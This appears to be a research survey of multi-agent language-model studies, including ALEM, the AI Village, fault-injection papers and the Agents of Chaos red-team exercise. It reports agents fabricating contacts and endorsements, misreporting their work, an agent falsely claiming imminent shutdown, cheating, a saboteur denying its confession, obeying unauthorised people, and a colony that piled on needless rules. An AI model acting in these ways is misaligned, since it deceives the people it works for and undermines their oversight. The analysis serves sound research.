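*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALEM (Amharic for "world"), a game much like Minecraft in which agents earn points for coordinating. A warrior, a forager and a miner try to survive as they explore nine levels, trade, make tools, build and fight. Some tasks require two or three agents to act on the same target in the same step. In others, one agent starts the work and another has to finish it within a short time. The game assigns these requirements at random in each episode, so agents can't memorise them.

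The parameter α sets how demanding the coordination is. As α rises, more of the joint tasks need all three agents, agents have less time for a handover, and they get worse at one another's jobs. The map and the number of joint tasks stay the same. A specialist always succeeds at its own job, while a non-specialist succeeds with probability 1 − α. On the easy setting (α = 0.3), a non-specialist needs 1.4 attempts on average, so it has little reason to look for a specialist. On the hard setting (α = 0.9), it needs ten, so finding the right teammate is usually worthwhile.

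Tessera and colleagues tested 13 models, each in teams of three copies, using 10 or 20 generated worlds per setting. They scored joint tasks (coordination) and ordinary tasks (base) separately, each as a percentage of the maximum reward.

| Team | Coordination, easy | Coordination, hard | Base, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.0% | 17.5% | 13.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.6% | 8.8% | 7.3% |
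| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 4.2% | 11.8% |
| Average of the 13 models | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.6% |
| Agents trained on a billion steps of the game | 22.0% | 17.6% | 13.6% |
| Scripted team that sees everything | 36.5% | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Three of the researchers | 28.3% | 18.9% | 24.4% |

The human scores come from one session per setting. On the hard setting, the researchers completed only 455 of 10,000 possible steps in two hours, so they could probably have scored higher with more time.

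GPT-5.4's results show why the separate scores matter. The model had the second-best base score of the 13, but several much smaller models earned about twice its coordination reward. It also traded more than any other model, so an observer who judged teamwork by counting friendly exchanges would have rated it an excellent teammate.

The adjustable difficulty has been less useful so far than hoped. The trained agents and the scripted team do worse as α rises, which suggests that the adjustment works. But the language models average about 6% of the total reward at every setting. Most of them complete so few joint tasks on the easy setting that their performance can't drop much on the hard one.

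The researchers could also remove one ability at a time while keeping everything else fixed. Without messages, Gemini's coordination score on the hard setting fell from 17.5% to 5.3% and Gemma-4-31B's from 8.8% to 3.8%, while their base scores changed much less. Yet in CooperBench, the test with two agents and two features, messages made no difference to the success rate. One likely reason is that an agent in ALEM soon sees whether its partner has turned up, whereas the agents in CooperBench had to rely on what they told each other. Without private notes, Gemini lost about four points and Gemma almost none. Gemini mostly used the notes for plans, and Gemma mostly for facts it could already see.

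### Why mixed teams coordinated worse

The researchers also tested six teams on the hard setting that each combined three different models. They compared each mixed team with the average score of three single-model teams, one for each of its models. All six mixed teams earned less coordination reward, by 3.3 percentage points on average. Five earned more base reward, and the average gain across all six was 1.1 points. Tessera and colleagues suggest that different models may have trouble matching how they communicate and plan.

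Much of this pattern could arise even if the models worked together perfectly. One strong agent can be enough for an ordinary achievement, which counts as soon as any agent unlocks it, but a task for three agents fails if any of them fails. Suppose three models succeed at their part of a task with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, regardless of their teammates.

| Requirement | Average of the three single-model teams | Mixed team |
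|---|---|---|
| At least one agent succeeds | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| All three agents succeed | 0.08 | 0.02 |

This isn't a quirk of the numbers. For any three probabilities a, b and c,

abc ≤ (a³ + b³ + c³) / 3,

so mixing can't improve the average on tasks that need everyone. Applying the same inequality to the chances of failure shows that mixing can't hurt on tasks that need only one agent.

But the arithmetic also implies that, on a task for three, a mixed team should do at least as well as three copies of its weakest member, and one team apparently didn't. With Gemini as the warrior and two Gemma models as its teammates, the coordination score was 5.0%, although the Gemma models scored 8.8% and 9.5% in single-model teams. Some of the shortfall may come from the models working poorly together. Gemini may also have been poorly suited to being the warrior, since the score rose to 8.6% when the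 three swapped roles and Gemini became the miner. Luck could have contributed too, since each team was tested in only ten worlds. A better test would mix models that coordinate about equally well in single-model teams, such as Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, because the arithmetic then predicts almost no loss.

### Fifty agents and one piece of bone meal

In October 2026, Y Combinator Labs and Olam Labs published a trial in which 50 agents, all running on GPT-6.1 Sol, had three hours in Minecraft to build a thriving civilisation. They exchanged about 5,900 messages, according to Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen*. Forty-six of them sent their first message to Ada, the first name in the directory, and Ada became the leader without a vote. Most of these identical agents made the same choice from the same list, just as 18 agents had picked the same name for their branches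 of code.

Twenty-two agents died on the first night. Agents who died lost only their equipment, but the colony became very cautious. Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado* recounts that Ada eventually told everyone to wait in lit shelters for safe tasks, and food ran short. The agents responded by adding record-keepers, permissions and new posts. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal and one wheat plant. After one agent ate a roast chicken that Ada had thrown to another, the colony banned throwing food, and agents warned against it in 85 later messages.

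Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that the researchers recognised similar behaviour from coding agents. This was a single run with one model, so nobody knows whether a smaller colony, or one without that first night, would have had the same result. The run does show that a team can have roles, rules and constant communication while producing very little.

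### Late changes and repeatable tests

In ALEM, removing messages lowered Gemini's coordination reward by about 12 points across ten generated worlds, with everything else the same. No simulated town can yet support a comparable claim, but ALEM can do so partly because it gives its agents very little history. At every step, an agent gets a new prompt with its last eight observations and actions, recent messages and a page of notes. An agent at step 5,000 therefore has about as much to read as one at step 50, and no laws, debts or old quarrels to deal with. The game also tells agents which targets need several of them, which is help that few workplaces offer. When Gemma-4-31B received only the rules of the underlying game, its coordination score fell from 8.8% to 0.7%.

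In the Claude town, where agents did have a past, deception was detected only later in the run. Akkil and colleagues had a language model check every logged action for rule-breaking, including lies. It flagged nothing in the first nine days, two actions on day 10, and 29 in total by the end, from about six episodes. In 18 of the 29, an agent had told others that it was out of credits and about to shut down when records showed that it still had some. The other 11 were part of declared experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how the town would react. The check could have missed earlier lies, but in a nine-day trial it would have found none. The late detection is also evidence against the researchers' suggestion that the first week largely reveals where a town is heading.

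A rise in flagged actions over a long run does not necessarily mean that a team is getting worse. In the Gemini town, the same check flagged about 37 actions a day over the first eight dates and 80 a day over the last nine. But the check also counted written mentions of crimes, and the longer a violent town runs, the more past crimes its agents have to write about.

Repeated restarts would combine the strengths of both methods. A tester could save the mixed town on day 3, before Flora's arson campaign, and run it to the end twenty times, disabling Flora's arson tool in half the runs. If Kade stole only in the runs with fires, and only from Flora, that would point to retaliation. If Kade also stole from agents that had never harmed it, the case for learned norms would be much stronger. The platform already keeps the agents' memories and relationships in a database, which is most of what such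 a restart needs.

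## The AI Village, a public trial lasting more than a year

The AI Village has run every weekday since 1 April 2025, whereas the simulated towns ran for 15 days at most. Its agents work on the open internet, where they have raised money, organised an event in a park and emailed charities. AI Digest, a charity that publishes demonstrations of current AI systems, runs the trial, and anyone can watch the agents live or read their logs.

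### From four agents to 27

The Village began with four agents running for two hours a day. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky counts 19 models and 16 goals between April and December of that year, and ten agents by the autumn. When Christine Kozobarich, an outside observer of the trial, described it in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, 27 agents were running for eight hours a day. Their models come from competing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

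Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Google account, and the agents talk in a group chat. AI Digest gives them a goal that lasts one to three weeks, such as reducing global poverty or competing to sell merchandise. Viewers could join the chat for the first few months, until AI Digest closed it to them. Its staff now send only a few steering messages a week.

According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, an agent receives its instructions, its memory file, recent chat messages and its own latest actions at each step. After about 40 actions, such as clicks or messages, it adds a note of the information it selects to its memory file and starts a new session without the rest. When the file gets too long, the agent condenses it. The file carries over from one goal to the next. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile of one of the longest-serving agents, reports that it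 has taken 358,414 computer actions and sent 43,181 messages. At one note for every 40 of these, it would have written about 10,000 notes.

### The contact list that never existed

In May 2025, the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. OpenAI's o3, which was responsible for finding a venue, invented a budget. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, it then told the other agents about a 93-person mailing list that did not exist.

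The other agents should have opened the list before acting on it. Asking o3 for details might not have helped, because it later reported hashes (codes calculated from a file's contents) for files that weren't there.

o3 told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create one and made an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story. A file now existed whose name matched the claim. Anyone who looked inside would have found no addresses, and the file's history would have shown that Sonnet had created it after o3 first mentioned the list. A tool that displayed "0 rows" beside the name could have made the first of these checks automatic.

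Instead, all four agents spent four days trying to recover the missing contacts. Tekofsky estimates that each agent spent more than eight hours on the search, about a sixth of the 48 hours they ran for this goal. The failed searches couldn't show whether the list had ever existed, because the agents might also have failed to find a real list that was lost. They needed to trace the claim back to its first appearance in the chat, which was an unsupported message from o3.

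The agents kept searching for a file after several people told them it had never existed. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), a dated log of the goal, records the search under way on day 63 of the Village. On day 73, a staff member was still explaining that one agent had imagined some lost sign-ups and the others had written them into their memories. The corrections arrived in the chat, where newer messages soon replaced them, while the false claim stayed in the memory files that the agents saw at every step. Staff could have removed the claim from all four files, or made each agent delete it and confirm the deletion.

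Claude Opus 4 eventually "rebuilt" the list from its mailbox, but the result contained the agents themselves and the Village's helpdesk. Sonnet made a similar list that included three venues, and o3 added some media outlets. The original list was described as 93 people who might come to an event, so comparing the new lists with that description would have exposed the mistake. Without that comparison, a file of real addresses would have been more convincing than an empty one.

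Meanwhile, real people had been signing up for the event. On day 76, according to the log, Opus 4 opened the sign-up form and found eight responses. The log is a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and comes with a warning that it may contain errors, but the event certainly took place, and 23 people came.

### How a rejection became an endorsement

The second case began in October 2025, when the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web page that helped people check whether they qualified for benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. According to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, only Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, replied. It turned the agents down in separate emails to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

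| What happened | Check that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal meant Heifer had reviewed the tool | Look for any mention of a review in the email |
| It told the team that Heifer had "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof" | Attach the email, so that the others can read it |
| Opus 4.1 added this claim to a memory file that already recorded its own rejection | Compare a new entry with existing ones about the same organisation |
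| Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, which o3 had done | Name the source of every test result |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool, and Opus 4.1 that it was "deploying globally" | Look at the tool's usage data, or ask Heifer |
| Later emails had Heifer checking more than 100 million people with it and cutting screening time by 90% | Have a person approve each message before it goes out |

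The claim was easiest to check at the start. Sonnet 4.5 had the rejection in front of it and could have reread the email in one action. By the last step, an agent would have had to search dozens of earlier emails to find where the claim came from.

Over two weeks, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails for this goal and the next one, most of which contained false statements. Only a few dozen reached anybody, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. AI Digest now requires agents to get its approval before they contact people who have not written to them first.

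Passing a claim around explains why several agents exaggerated the same Heifer story, but probably not why they exaggerated at all. For their next goal, the same agents promoted a puzzle game to journalists, without a false claim from a teammate to build on. Most of them started accurately and began inventing users and testimonials after five to ten emails. An agent that keeps working from its own earlier messages can therefore inflate a claim without help. The model also matters, since Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails and all of them were truthful.

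AI Digest found no sign in the agents' reasoning that they meant to deceive anyone about Heifer. Deliberate fabrication seems rare but does happen. In a review of 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning, Tekofsky reports 64 cases in which an agent said it would make something up and then did.

### Why conclusions outlast doubts

When an agent rewrites its memory, it is more likely to lose the doubts about a conclusion than the conclusion itself. "Heifer validated the tool" is short and useful for the next email, while the reasons for doubting it take more words and suggest no action. If each rewrite keeps a conclusion with probability 0.99 and the doubt about it with probability 0.9, then after 20 rewrites the conclusion survives with probability 0.99²⁰ = 0.82 and the doubt with probability 0.9²⁰ = 0.12. If the two losses are independent, the agent has the conclusion without the doubt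 in 72% of cases, and has no way of knowing that the doubt ever existed.

Kozobarich quotes Claude Opus 4.5 on this: "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle." She found that agents often catch such mistakes within a session because they can still check their action logs. After several summaries, they take the conclusion as given.

AI Digest suspects that o3 got into the habit of inventing things because it filled gaps in its information with plausible placeholders, such as a made-up username, and then treated them as real after its memory was shortened. Rewriting a memory can also add to it. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro noted that some online discussions were only agents talking in circles and were best avoided. Tekofsky (2026) found in *More capable AI, less money raised* that a later rewrite had turned this note into a list of forbidden discussions that might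 cause "context collapse within the simulation".

The agents know that they forget and leave guides, lessons and histories for their successors. According to Kozobarich, the agents rarely read these records. They write onboarding guides without pointing newcomers to them and rediscover lessons already on file. AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, which the agents apparently wrote themselves, mentions 253 web pages documenting one three-hour event.

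Much of this neglect comes from how the agents get their information. An agent sees its memory file automatically, but it sees the archive only if it decides to look, and an agent that has forgotten a lesson has no reason to look for it. The archive is also hard to keep up with. If 27 agents each leave one 500-word note a day, it grows by 13,500 words a day. Agents can now ask another model questions about old chat transcripts, which it reads for them, but they still have to suspect that they have forgotten something.

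### How a condition turns into a remark

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar loss in controlled handoffs. In each of 1,296 runs, a reviewing agent correctly found that an action was forbidden until a condition was met. For example, nobody could send a document outside the company before the security team had approved it. A model then turned the review into a summary, note or plan, and another agent chose what to do without seeing the original policy.

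When the finding was passed on unchanged, it always survived. After several rounds of summarising, it was weakened or missing in 97.2% of the handoffs, and the last agent took the forbidden action in 31.9% of runs. The missing approval was often still mentioned, but only as a formality to complete later.

The instructions in a handoff affected the next agent's actions more than the amount of background did. In one comparison, agents took the forbidden action in 81.2% of runs with damaged handoffs. Restoring only the missing condition reduced this to 73.4%, while adding only a label with an instruction to stop reduced it to zero. In another comparison, telling agents to check their authorisation cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. The handoffs were still just as damaged, but a tester who looked only at the final actions would have concluded that they were fine.

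The percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work. The tasks were synthetic, the rounds of summarising were simulated in a single response, and the last agent's default instructions allowed it to proceed unless it was explicitly blocked. The comparison between damaged and repaired handoffs is more informative than the percentages.

In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call the broader problem "constraint drift", meaning that a safety rule gradually stops governing what agents do as it passes through memory, delegation and messages. They illustrate it with 4,979 saved traces from a privacy benchmark. Private information leaked into 27.2% of final outputs, 46.7% of entries in shared memory and 68.8% of sets of messages between agents. Filtering the final outputs cut their leak rate to 2.9% but left the rates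 for memory and messages unchanged. Checking every message and memory entry as well reduced the share of traces with any leak from 68.9% to 5.7%.

These figures are a good reason to monitor what agents tell each other. They don't show that agents follow rules less closely over time, because Li and colleagues didn't compare early and late parts of a run. The agents may have ignored the privacy rule in their messages from the start. The checks also ran on saved logs, so nobody knows how the agents would have reacted if their messages had been censored.

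### Agreement by luck

In the Village, each agent that repeated a claim made it look better supported. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, studied how agents come to agree when no answer is better than any other. In a naming game, one agent at a time tells another what it calls an object, and the listener remembers the answer. Agents earn nothing for agreeing, yet groups running on GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5 settled on a single name.

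In Tanaka's model, an agent that hears a name moves its preference a fraction α of the way towards that name. Suppose α is 0.2 and a listener is evenly split between "Dog" and "Cat". If it hears "Dog", its preference for that name rises from 50% to 60%, even if the speaker chose the name at random. The listener is then more likely to say "Dog" to the next agent.

Tanaka calls this memetic drift, after the random changes that geneticists call drift. If the agents have a slight bias h towards one name, the probability that it wins is approximately

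1 / (1 + e^(−mNh/α)),

where N is the number of agents and m the number of names in each message. Take h = 0.01, which means that an undecided agent says "Cat" 50.25% of the time, with α = 0.2 and one name per message. "Cat" then wins about 60% of the time in a group of 8, 98% in a group of 80, and practically always in a group of 800. Tanaka's experiments with GPT-4o showed the same pattern. Groups of 8 varied from run to run, while groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat".

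A small team may therefore agree by luck, and a large team may agree because its members share a faint bias. Repeating the run reveals luck but not shared bias, because a large team will reach the same biased answer every time. However, agents in the naming game have no way to check whether "Cat" is correct, whereas the Village agents could have opened the empty file.

### False memories, before and after a summary

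*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) first tested 13 models, each working alone, on 4,838 factual multiple-choice questions. Each model then saw other agents argue for a wrong answer with made-up evidence. It answered again either immediately or in a new conversation, where it had only a summary of the discussion. The table shows how many of the models' initially correct answers became wrong.

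| Model | Immediately after the discussion | From a memory summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% |

For 12 of the 13 models, the false belief was weaker after the summary. This seems to contradict the Village, where summaries preserved false beliefs. The belief probably weakened because these models had already answered the questions correctly from their training and could fall back on that knowledge once the persuasive discussion was gone. But no model could know from its training whether a mailing list existed in the Village's files. An agent's memory is most dangerous for facts about its own project, because it has no other source for them unless it checks.

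Xu and colleagues emphasise an even larger recovery by GPT-5, from 31.03% to 1.67%, when the other agents played coordinated roles such as expert and doubter. The 1.67% figure is hard to accept. GPT-5 got 17.63% of the questions wrong alone, so losing 1.67% of its correct answers could raise its error rate to 19% at most, but the paper reports 39.33% for the same condition. Several other models' results in that condition have the same inconsistency, but the figures in the table do not.

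Instructing agents to settle on their own answer first and justify any change reduced the share of correct answers that GPT-4o gave up immediately after the discussion from 46.0% to 17.8%. But training can overcorrect. A version of Llama trained only to resist false claims abandoned 38.5% of its correct answers when the other agents supported them. Training it to accept good advice as well reduced this to 1.1%, and it still resisted most false claims.

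### Did the Village's agents get worse with age?

The Village is longer and more realistic than any of these experiments, but it can't show by itself that agents deteriorate over time, because the goals, models, tools, daily hours and amount of human help all changed during the trial.

The closest thing to a repeated task was a charity fundraiser, in which the agents raised about $2,000 in 2025 but only $510 in 2026. Tekofsky attributes the fall mainly to a smaller audience of humans, who had given most of the donations. By 2026, the chat was closed to viewers, AI fundraising was no longer a novelty, and the agents mostly advertised to other AIs. The models were also newer and more capable, so the lower total is not evidence that agents deteriorate over time.

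Gemini 2.5 Pro is a more interesting case because the model stayed the same for over a year. In 2026, it spent weeks convinced that a hostile adversary was sabotaging its computer, and AI Digest asked the other agents to help. *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (AI Digest, 2026) reports that basic network tests disproved the theory, and that the agent withdrew it and returned to work the same afternoon. This quick recovery suggests that the problem was in its notes about its environment, and that outside facts could correct it. But the agent had also spent two weeks in 2025 believing it was trapped, when it was only misclicking. It was already prone to such beliefs early on, so the 2026 episode doesn't establish that it got worse.

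As Tekofsky points out, the Village runs only one instance of almost every model, each with its own history. AI Digest could separate the effects of the model from those of its history by giving fresh copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro the same computer and goal, as in the comparison of fresh and aged agents described earlier.

The Village also doesn't show how often such failures happen. AI Digest publishes the episodes it finds striking and says it can examine only a fraction of what the agents do. Its model-written summaries are also unreliable on details. According to one on its timeline, the charities sent no replies, which would leave out both of Heifer's rejections. AI Digest has since released more than a year of transcripts, so researchers can now count the failures.

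It is also unclear how much the agents gain from working as a team. In a few trials, AI Digest gave a Village goal to a single agent, which typically did about as well as the whole group. Sharing did help in a games contest, where agents copied one another's choice of winnable games and scored more than they would have alone. But the same readiness to believe teammates had also led them to look for the list.

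### What newer models have fixed

By the end of 2025, the agents stayed on task longer, gave up less easily and made up less information. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2 had not invented resources or abandoned its goals, as o3 had, and that Claude Opus 4.5 built 18 exhibits for a digital museum while Claude 3.7 Sonnet built 8. AI Digest had by then removed o3 for repeatedly spreading false information, so some of the group's improvement came from removing its least reliable member.

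Other habits have persisted. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* notes that Gemini models still casually make up data and that GPT-5.5 cheated at Wordle. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, another model-written profile, describes that agent as the most likely to announce success too early. According to Kozobarich, when the agents worried that people wouldn't trust a fundraiser run by AI, they put more effort into ways of verifying donations than into finding donors.

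Newer agents can still talk one another out of correct beliefs. In 2026, they built a game together while secretly chosen saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the public chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat. Some agents couldn't find the message and began to doubt the logs. The agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

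## Teams tested with faults and hostile messages

No one deliberately planted the false claim that sent the Village's agents looking for a mailing list for days, so AI Digest could only reconstruct afterwards how it had spread. In fault injection, by contrast, a tester introduces a known fault, such as a lost message or a corrupted result, and compares the run with a normal run of the same team on the same task. Engineers have long tested hardware and networks this way, but *ResMAS* (2026) points out that research on agent teams concentrated on deliberate attacks and overlooked ordinary errors.

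### The same task with and without a fault

Suppose a team writes market reports. A searcher finds figures, an analyst interprets them and a writer produces the report. In a normal run, the team gets 160 of 200 reports right. The tester repeats those 160 tasks but changes one sales figure in the searcher's message to the analyst. The traces might show the following.

| What happened to the false figure | Tasks | Correct reports |
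|---|---|---|
| Repaired: an agent noticed it and restored the right figure | 60 | 56 |
| Contained: an agent noticed it and left it out | 30 | 20 |
| Amplified: later agents built on it | 70 | 24 |
| Total | 160 | 100 |

The team now fails on 60 of the 160 tasks, or 37.5%. Some of these failures would have happened without the fault, because agents don't always repeat a success. If a second normal run of the 160 tasks produces 8 failures, the fault accounts for about 52 of the 60, or 32.5% of all tasks.

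In 24 tasks, the false figure spread but the report still passed, perhaps because the figure didn't affect its conclusion. A tester who looked only at the reports would count these runs as robust, although no agent had caught the error.

The test measures how much damage the fault does once it occurs. To predict the damage in practice, the tester also needs to know how often the fault occurs. If searchers make this kind of mistake in 2% of tasks, the team will lose about 0.65% of its reports (0.02 × 0.325).

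The software for such tests is still basic. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a program that disturbs messages between agents, model calls or tool calls. It saves matching traces of the normal and disturbed runs, but a person has to compare them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests choosing faults by replaying failures from earlier trials and checking for gaps against the Berkeley list of failure types.

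### When a second route helps

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disturbed the messages of teams working on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair. They matched disturbed runs with normal ones and repeated each three times, for more than 29,000 runs in total.

They compared three arrangements. In a chain, a worker gathers evidence, a verifier checks it and a third agent decides. In the second, one supervisor does the checking and deciding. The third is the chain with an extra route that carries the worker's evidence directly to the deciding agent.

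Teams with the extra route succeeded in 53.0% of disturbed runs, compared with 3.3% for the plain chain and 3.2% for the supervisor. Much of this gap comes from the choice of faults, because five of the six faults in the main experiment hit the worker's evidence on its way to the next agent, and the extra route duplicates that message. When a fault struck before the worker had any evidence to send, the extra route made a difference of less than one percentage point.

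A team without an extra route can still recover if an agent has reason to look for the missing information again. In the website administration tasks, chains and supervised teams that lost a page of results succeeded in 35 to 76% of runs. Zhou and colleagues followed 110 of these runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The worker later received another table of results in 82 of them, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without another table failed. When the same teams lost the worker's final evidence instead, no agent went back to the website and every run failed.

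Missing messages usually cause a visible problem, such as a timeout, but incomplete ones can look normal. Of the failures caused by incomplete messages, 76.2% were silent, meaning that the team carried on without any warning and then failed, compared with 2.3% of those caused by lost requests. The extra route barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of runs with the plain chain and 16.6% with the extra route. They made up about half of the failures that remained with the extra route.

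Some of these failures had the right answer, because Zhou and colleagues also required evidence in some tasks. In one published example, the answer was correct but three required pieces of evidence were missing. That standard makes sense if somebody has to check the work later, but it produces higher failure rates than grading the answers alone.

The remedy has to match the fault. In a smaller experiment with 106 failures, resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates fixed 68%. Checking the evidence and fetching it again when something was missing fixed the other 32%, and neither remedy fixed any of the failures that the other did. Fetching again worked only if the new copy arrived intact. It fixed all 18 runs of the plain chain when the fault affected only the first delivery, and none of 18 when the fault also affected the replacement.

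### Fifteen faults in three systems

Faults can also start inside an agent or in its instructions. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, defined 15 types:

- An agent makes an impossible plan, leaves out essential information, invents facts, loses part of its memory or runs out of room in its context.
- It picks the wrong tool, gives a tool the wrong values or formats the request incorrectly.
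- Its instructions mix two roles or tell it to trust another agent unconditionally.
- The user's request is contradictory or vague.
- Messages arrive many times over, return to their sender or go to the wrong agents.

The researchers produced these faults by editing instructions, rewriting agents' outputs before they reached the recipient, and redirecting messages. They tested three existing systems, each with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence of steps, but its agents share a pool of messages. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and its judge sends doubtful answers back for criticism and revision. Camel uses two agents, one playing a user and the other an assistant, to shop online.

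The robustness score is the share of tasks a system solved in the normal run that it still solves with the fault. Where the table gives two figures, the first is GPT-5's.

| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible plan | 56%, 44% | above 89% with both |
| Mixed roles | 24 to 32% | 79%, 91% |
| Instruction to trust another agent unconditionally | 0%, 0% | 6%, 71% |
| Contradictory or vague request | at most 14% | 17 to 41% |
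| Repeated or misdirected messages | above 93% | not applicable |

Table-Critic's loop of judging and revising probably explains how it withstood impossible plans, since an agent could reject a plan before it did any damage. MetaGPT's shared pool helped when an agent left out essential information. Other agents could still find the information there, and the score stayed above 90%, compared with about 67% for Camel. MetaGPT also handled repeated messages well because ordinary program code filtered them out before any agent had to process them.

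These comparisons are weaker evidence about structure than those by Zhou and colleagues, who gave every arrangement the same tasks. Table-Critic and MetaGPT did different work, and a bad plan may be easier to correct when answering a question about a table than when writing a program. Jia and colleagues also ran each task only once per condition. Camel solved at most 38% of its tasks normally, so some of its successes were probably lucky, and some of its losses would have occurred in a second normal run.

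The low scores for contradictory and vague requests should be interpreted differently, because a team can't reliably produce what the user originally wanted if, for example, "sort by revenue" becomes "organise the data appropriately". The team should ask for clarification, but the researchers found that in some systems, agents that noticed the problem had no way to ask.

Stronger models helped with only some faults. When MetaGPT faced invented facts, GPT-5 scored 45% and DeepSeek-V3 23%, apparently because GPT-5 was better at comparing a claim with the original task. But GPT-5 did far worse when Table-Critic's judge was told to accept everything and the researchers then inserted errors. GPT-5 followed the instruction and let the errors through, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it, which kept the errors from spoiling the answer.

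Jia and colleagues conclude that agents should treat instructions from other parts of the system with more caution. That may be right for messages from other agents, but it is risky for an agent's own standing instructions, because a judge that learns to disregard bad ones may disregard good ones too. Preventing unauthorised changes to those instructions would remove the need for this caution.

Changing the model helped even less in Zhou and colleagues' tests, since a better model still can't use evidence that never reaches it. Switching among their three models rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, while changing to the arrangement with the extra route rescued at least 19.3%.

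### How often later agents correct an early mistake

Inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those agents make on their own. Barrak (2025) studied errors the agents made themselves in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, using a chain of three agents that answered multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor answered after seeing the proposal, and a critic could change the result. Recording all three answers showed where each mistake began and whether a later agent corrected it.

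The published repair rates for executors are low, between 1.3% and 10.0%, but they seem to be percentages of all questions, including those the planner had already got right. Claude Sonnet 4's 10.01%, for example, matches 79 repairs in 789 questions from AGIEval, a set of exam questions and one of the study's three benchmarks. The planners' error rates allow an estimate of the share of wrong answers each executor repaired, assuming that a planner's error rate was the same in every team.

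| Executor | Published repair rate | Estimated share of wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.0% | about 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.3% | about 14% |
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | about 8% |

Repair was therefore rare for two of the models but not for Claude. The estimates aren't a fair ranking of the models, because each received a different mix of errors. Most of the errors Claude received came from GPT-4o, the weakest planner, while Gemini as executor received only Claude's errors and its own. GPT-4o mostly received errors from another copy of itself, and it would be likely to make the same ones.

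In the team with GPT-4o as planner, Claude as executor and Gemini as critic, the share of wrong answers on AGIEval fell from about 40% at the start to 9% at the end. The 40% figure assumes that GPT-4o planned as well there as it did on average. Gemini alone got only 8% wrong, so the later agents may have been solving the questions afresh rather than finding faults in the planner's work.

Barrak credits a structured handoff with raising accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The largest gain was on programming questions, where a team of three Claude agents went from 61% to 98%. But Claude's first answers as planner, given before any handoff, were already right 96% of the time, so nearly all of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps clearer instructions or more room to reason. Multiple-choice questions also make errors easier to fix than they would be in a long project, because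 a later agent can replace a wrong letter without undoing any work built on it.

### Two weeks of deliberate provocation

A hostile person, unlike an injected fault, can change tactics after each refusal. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, tested this in February 2026 by having twenty researchers try for two weeks to make six agents fail. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. All six used OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to tools and messaging services. They had email accounts, lasting memory files, access to group chats and a virtual machine each.

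The paper describes eleven main cases, including leaked emails, destroyed settings and agents that obeyed people who had no authority over them. The agents resisted in most of the five other cases it describes. One agent, for example, refused to spread a harmful message to other agents. It also refused more than 14 variations of a separate attempt to get restricted technical information.

Agents passed both useful and harmful information to each other. One agent that had learned to download research papers taught another, and together they worked out why the method failed on the second machine. In another case, an agent adopted a set of rules that an outsider could still edit. It then shared the rules with another agent without being asked, which gave the outsider a possible way to influence that agent too.

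Agents can pass on warnings in the same way. Two agents, Doug and Mira, received the same suspicious request. Doug refused it and Mira complied. After they exchanged summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira about the pattern, and Mira promised to refuse in future. The researchers found no lasting record of this promise in Mira's memory files, so Mira may not have retained the warning after the conversation.

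### The exchange reported to have lasted nine days

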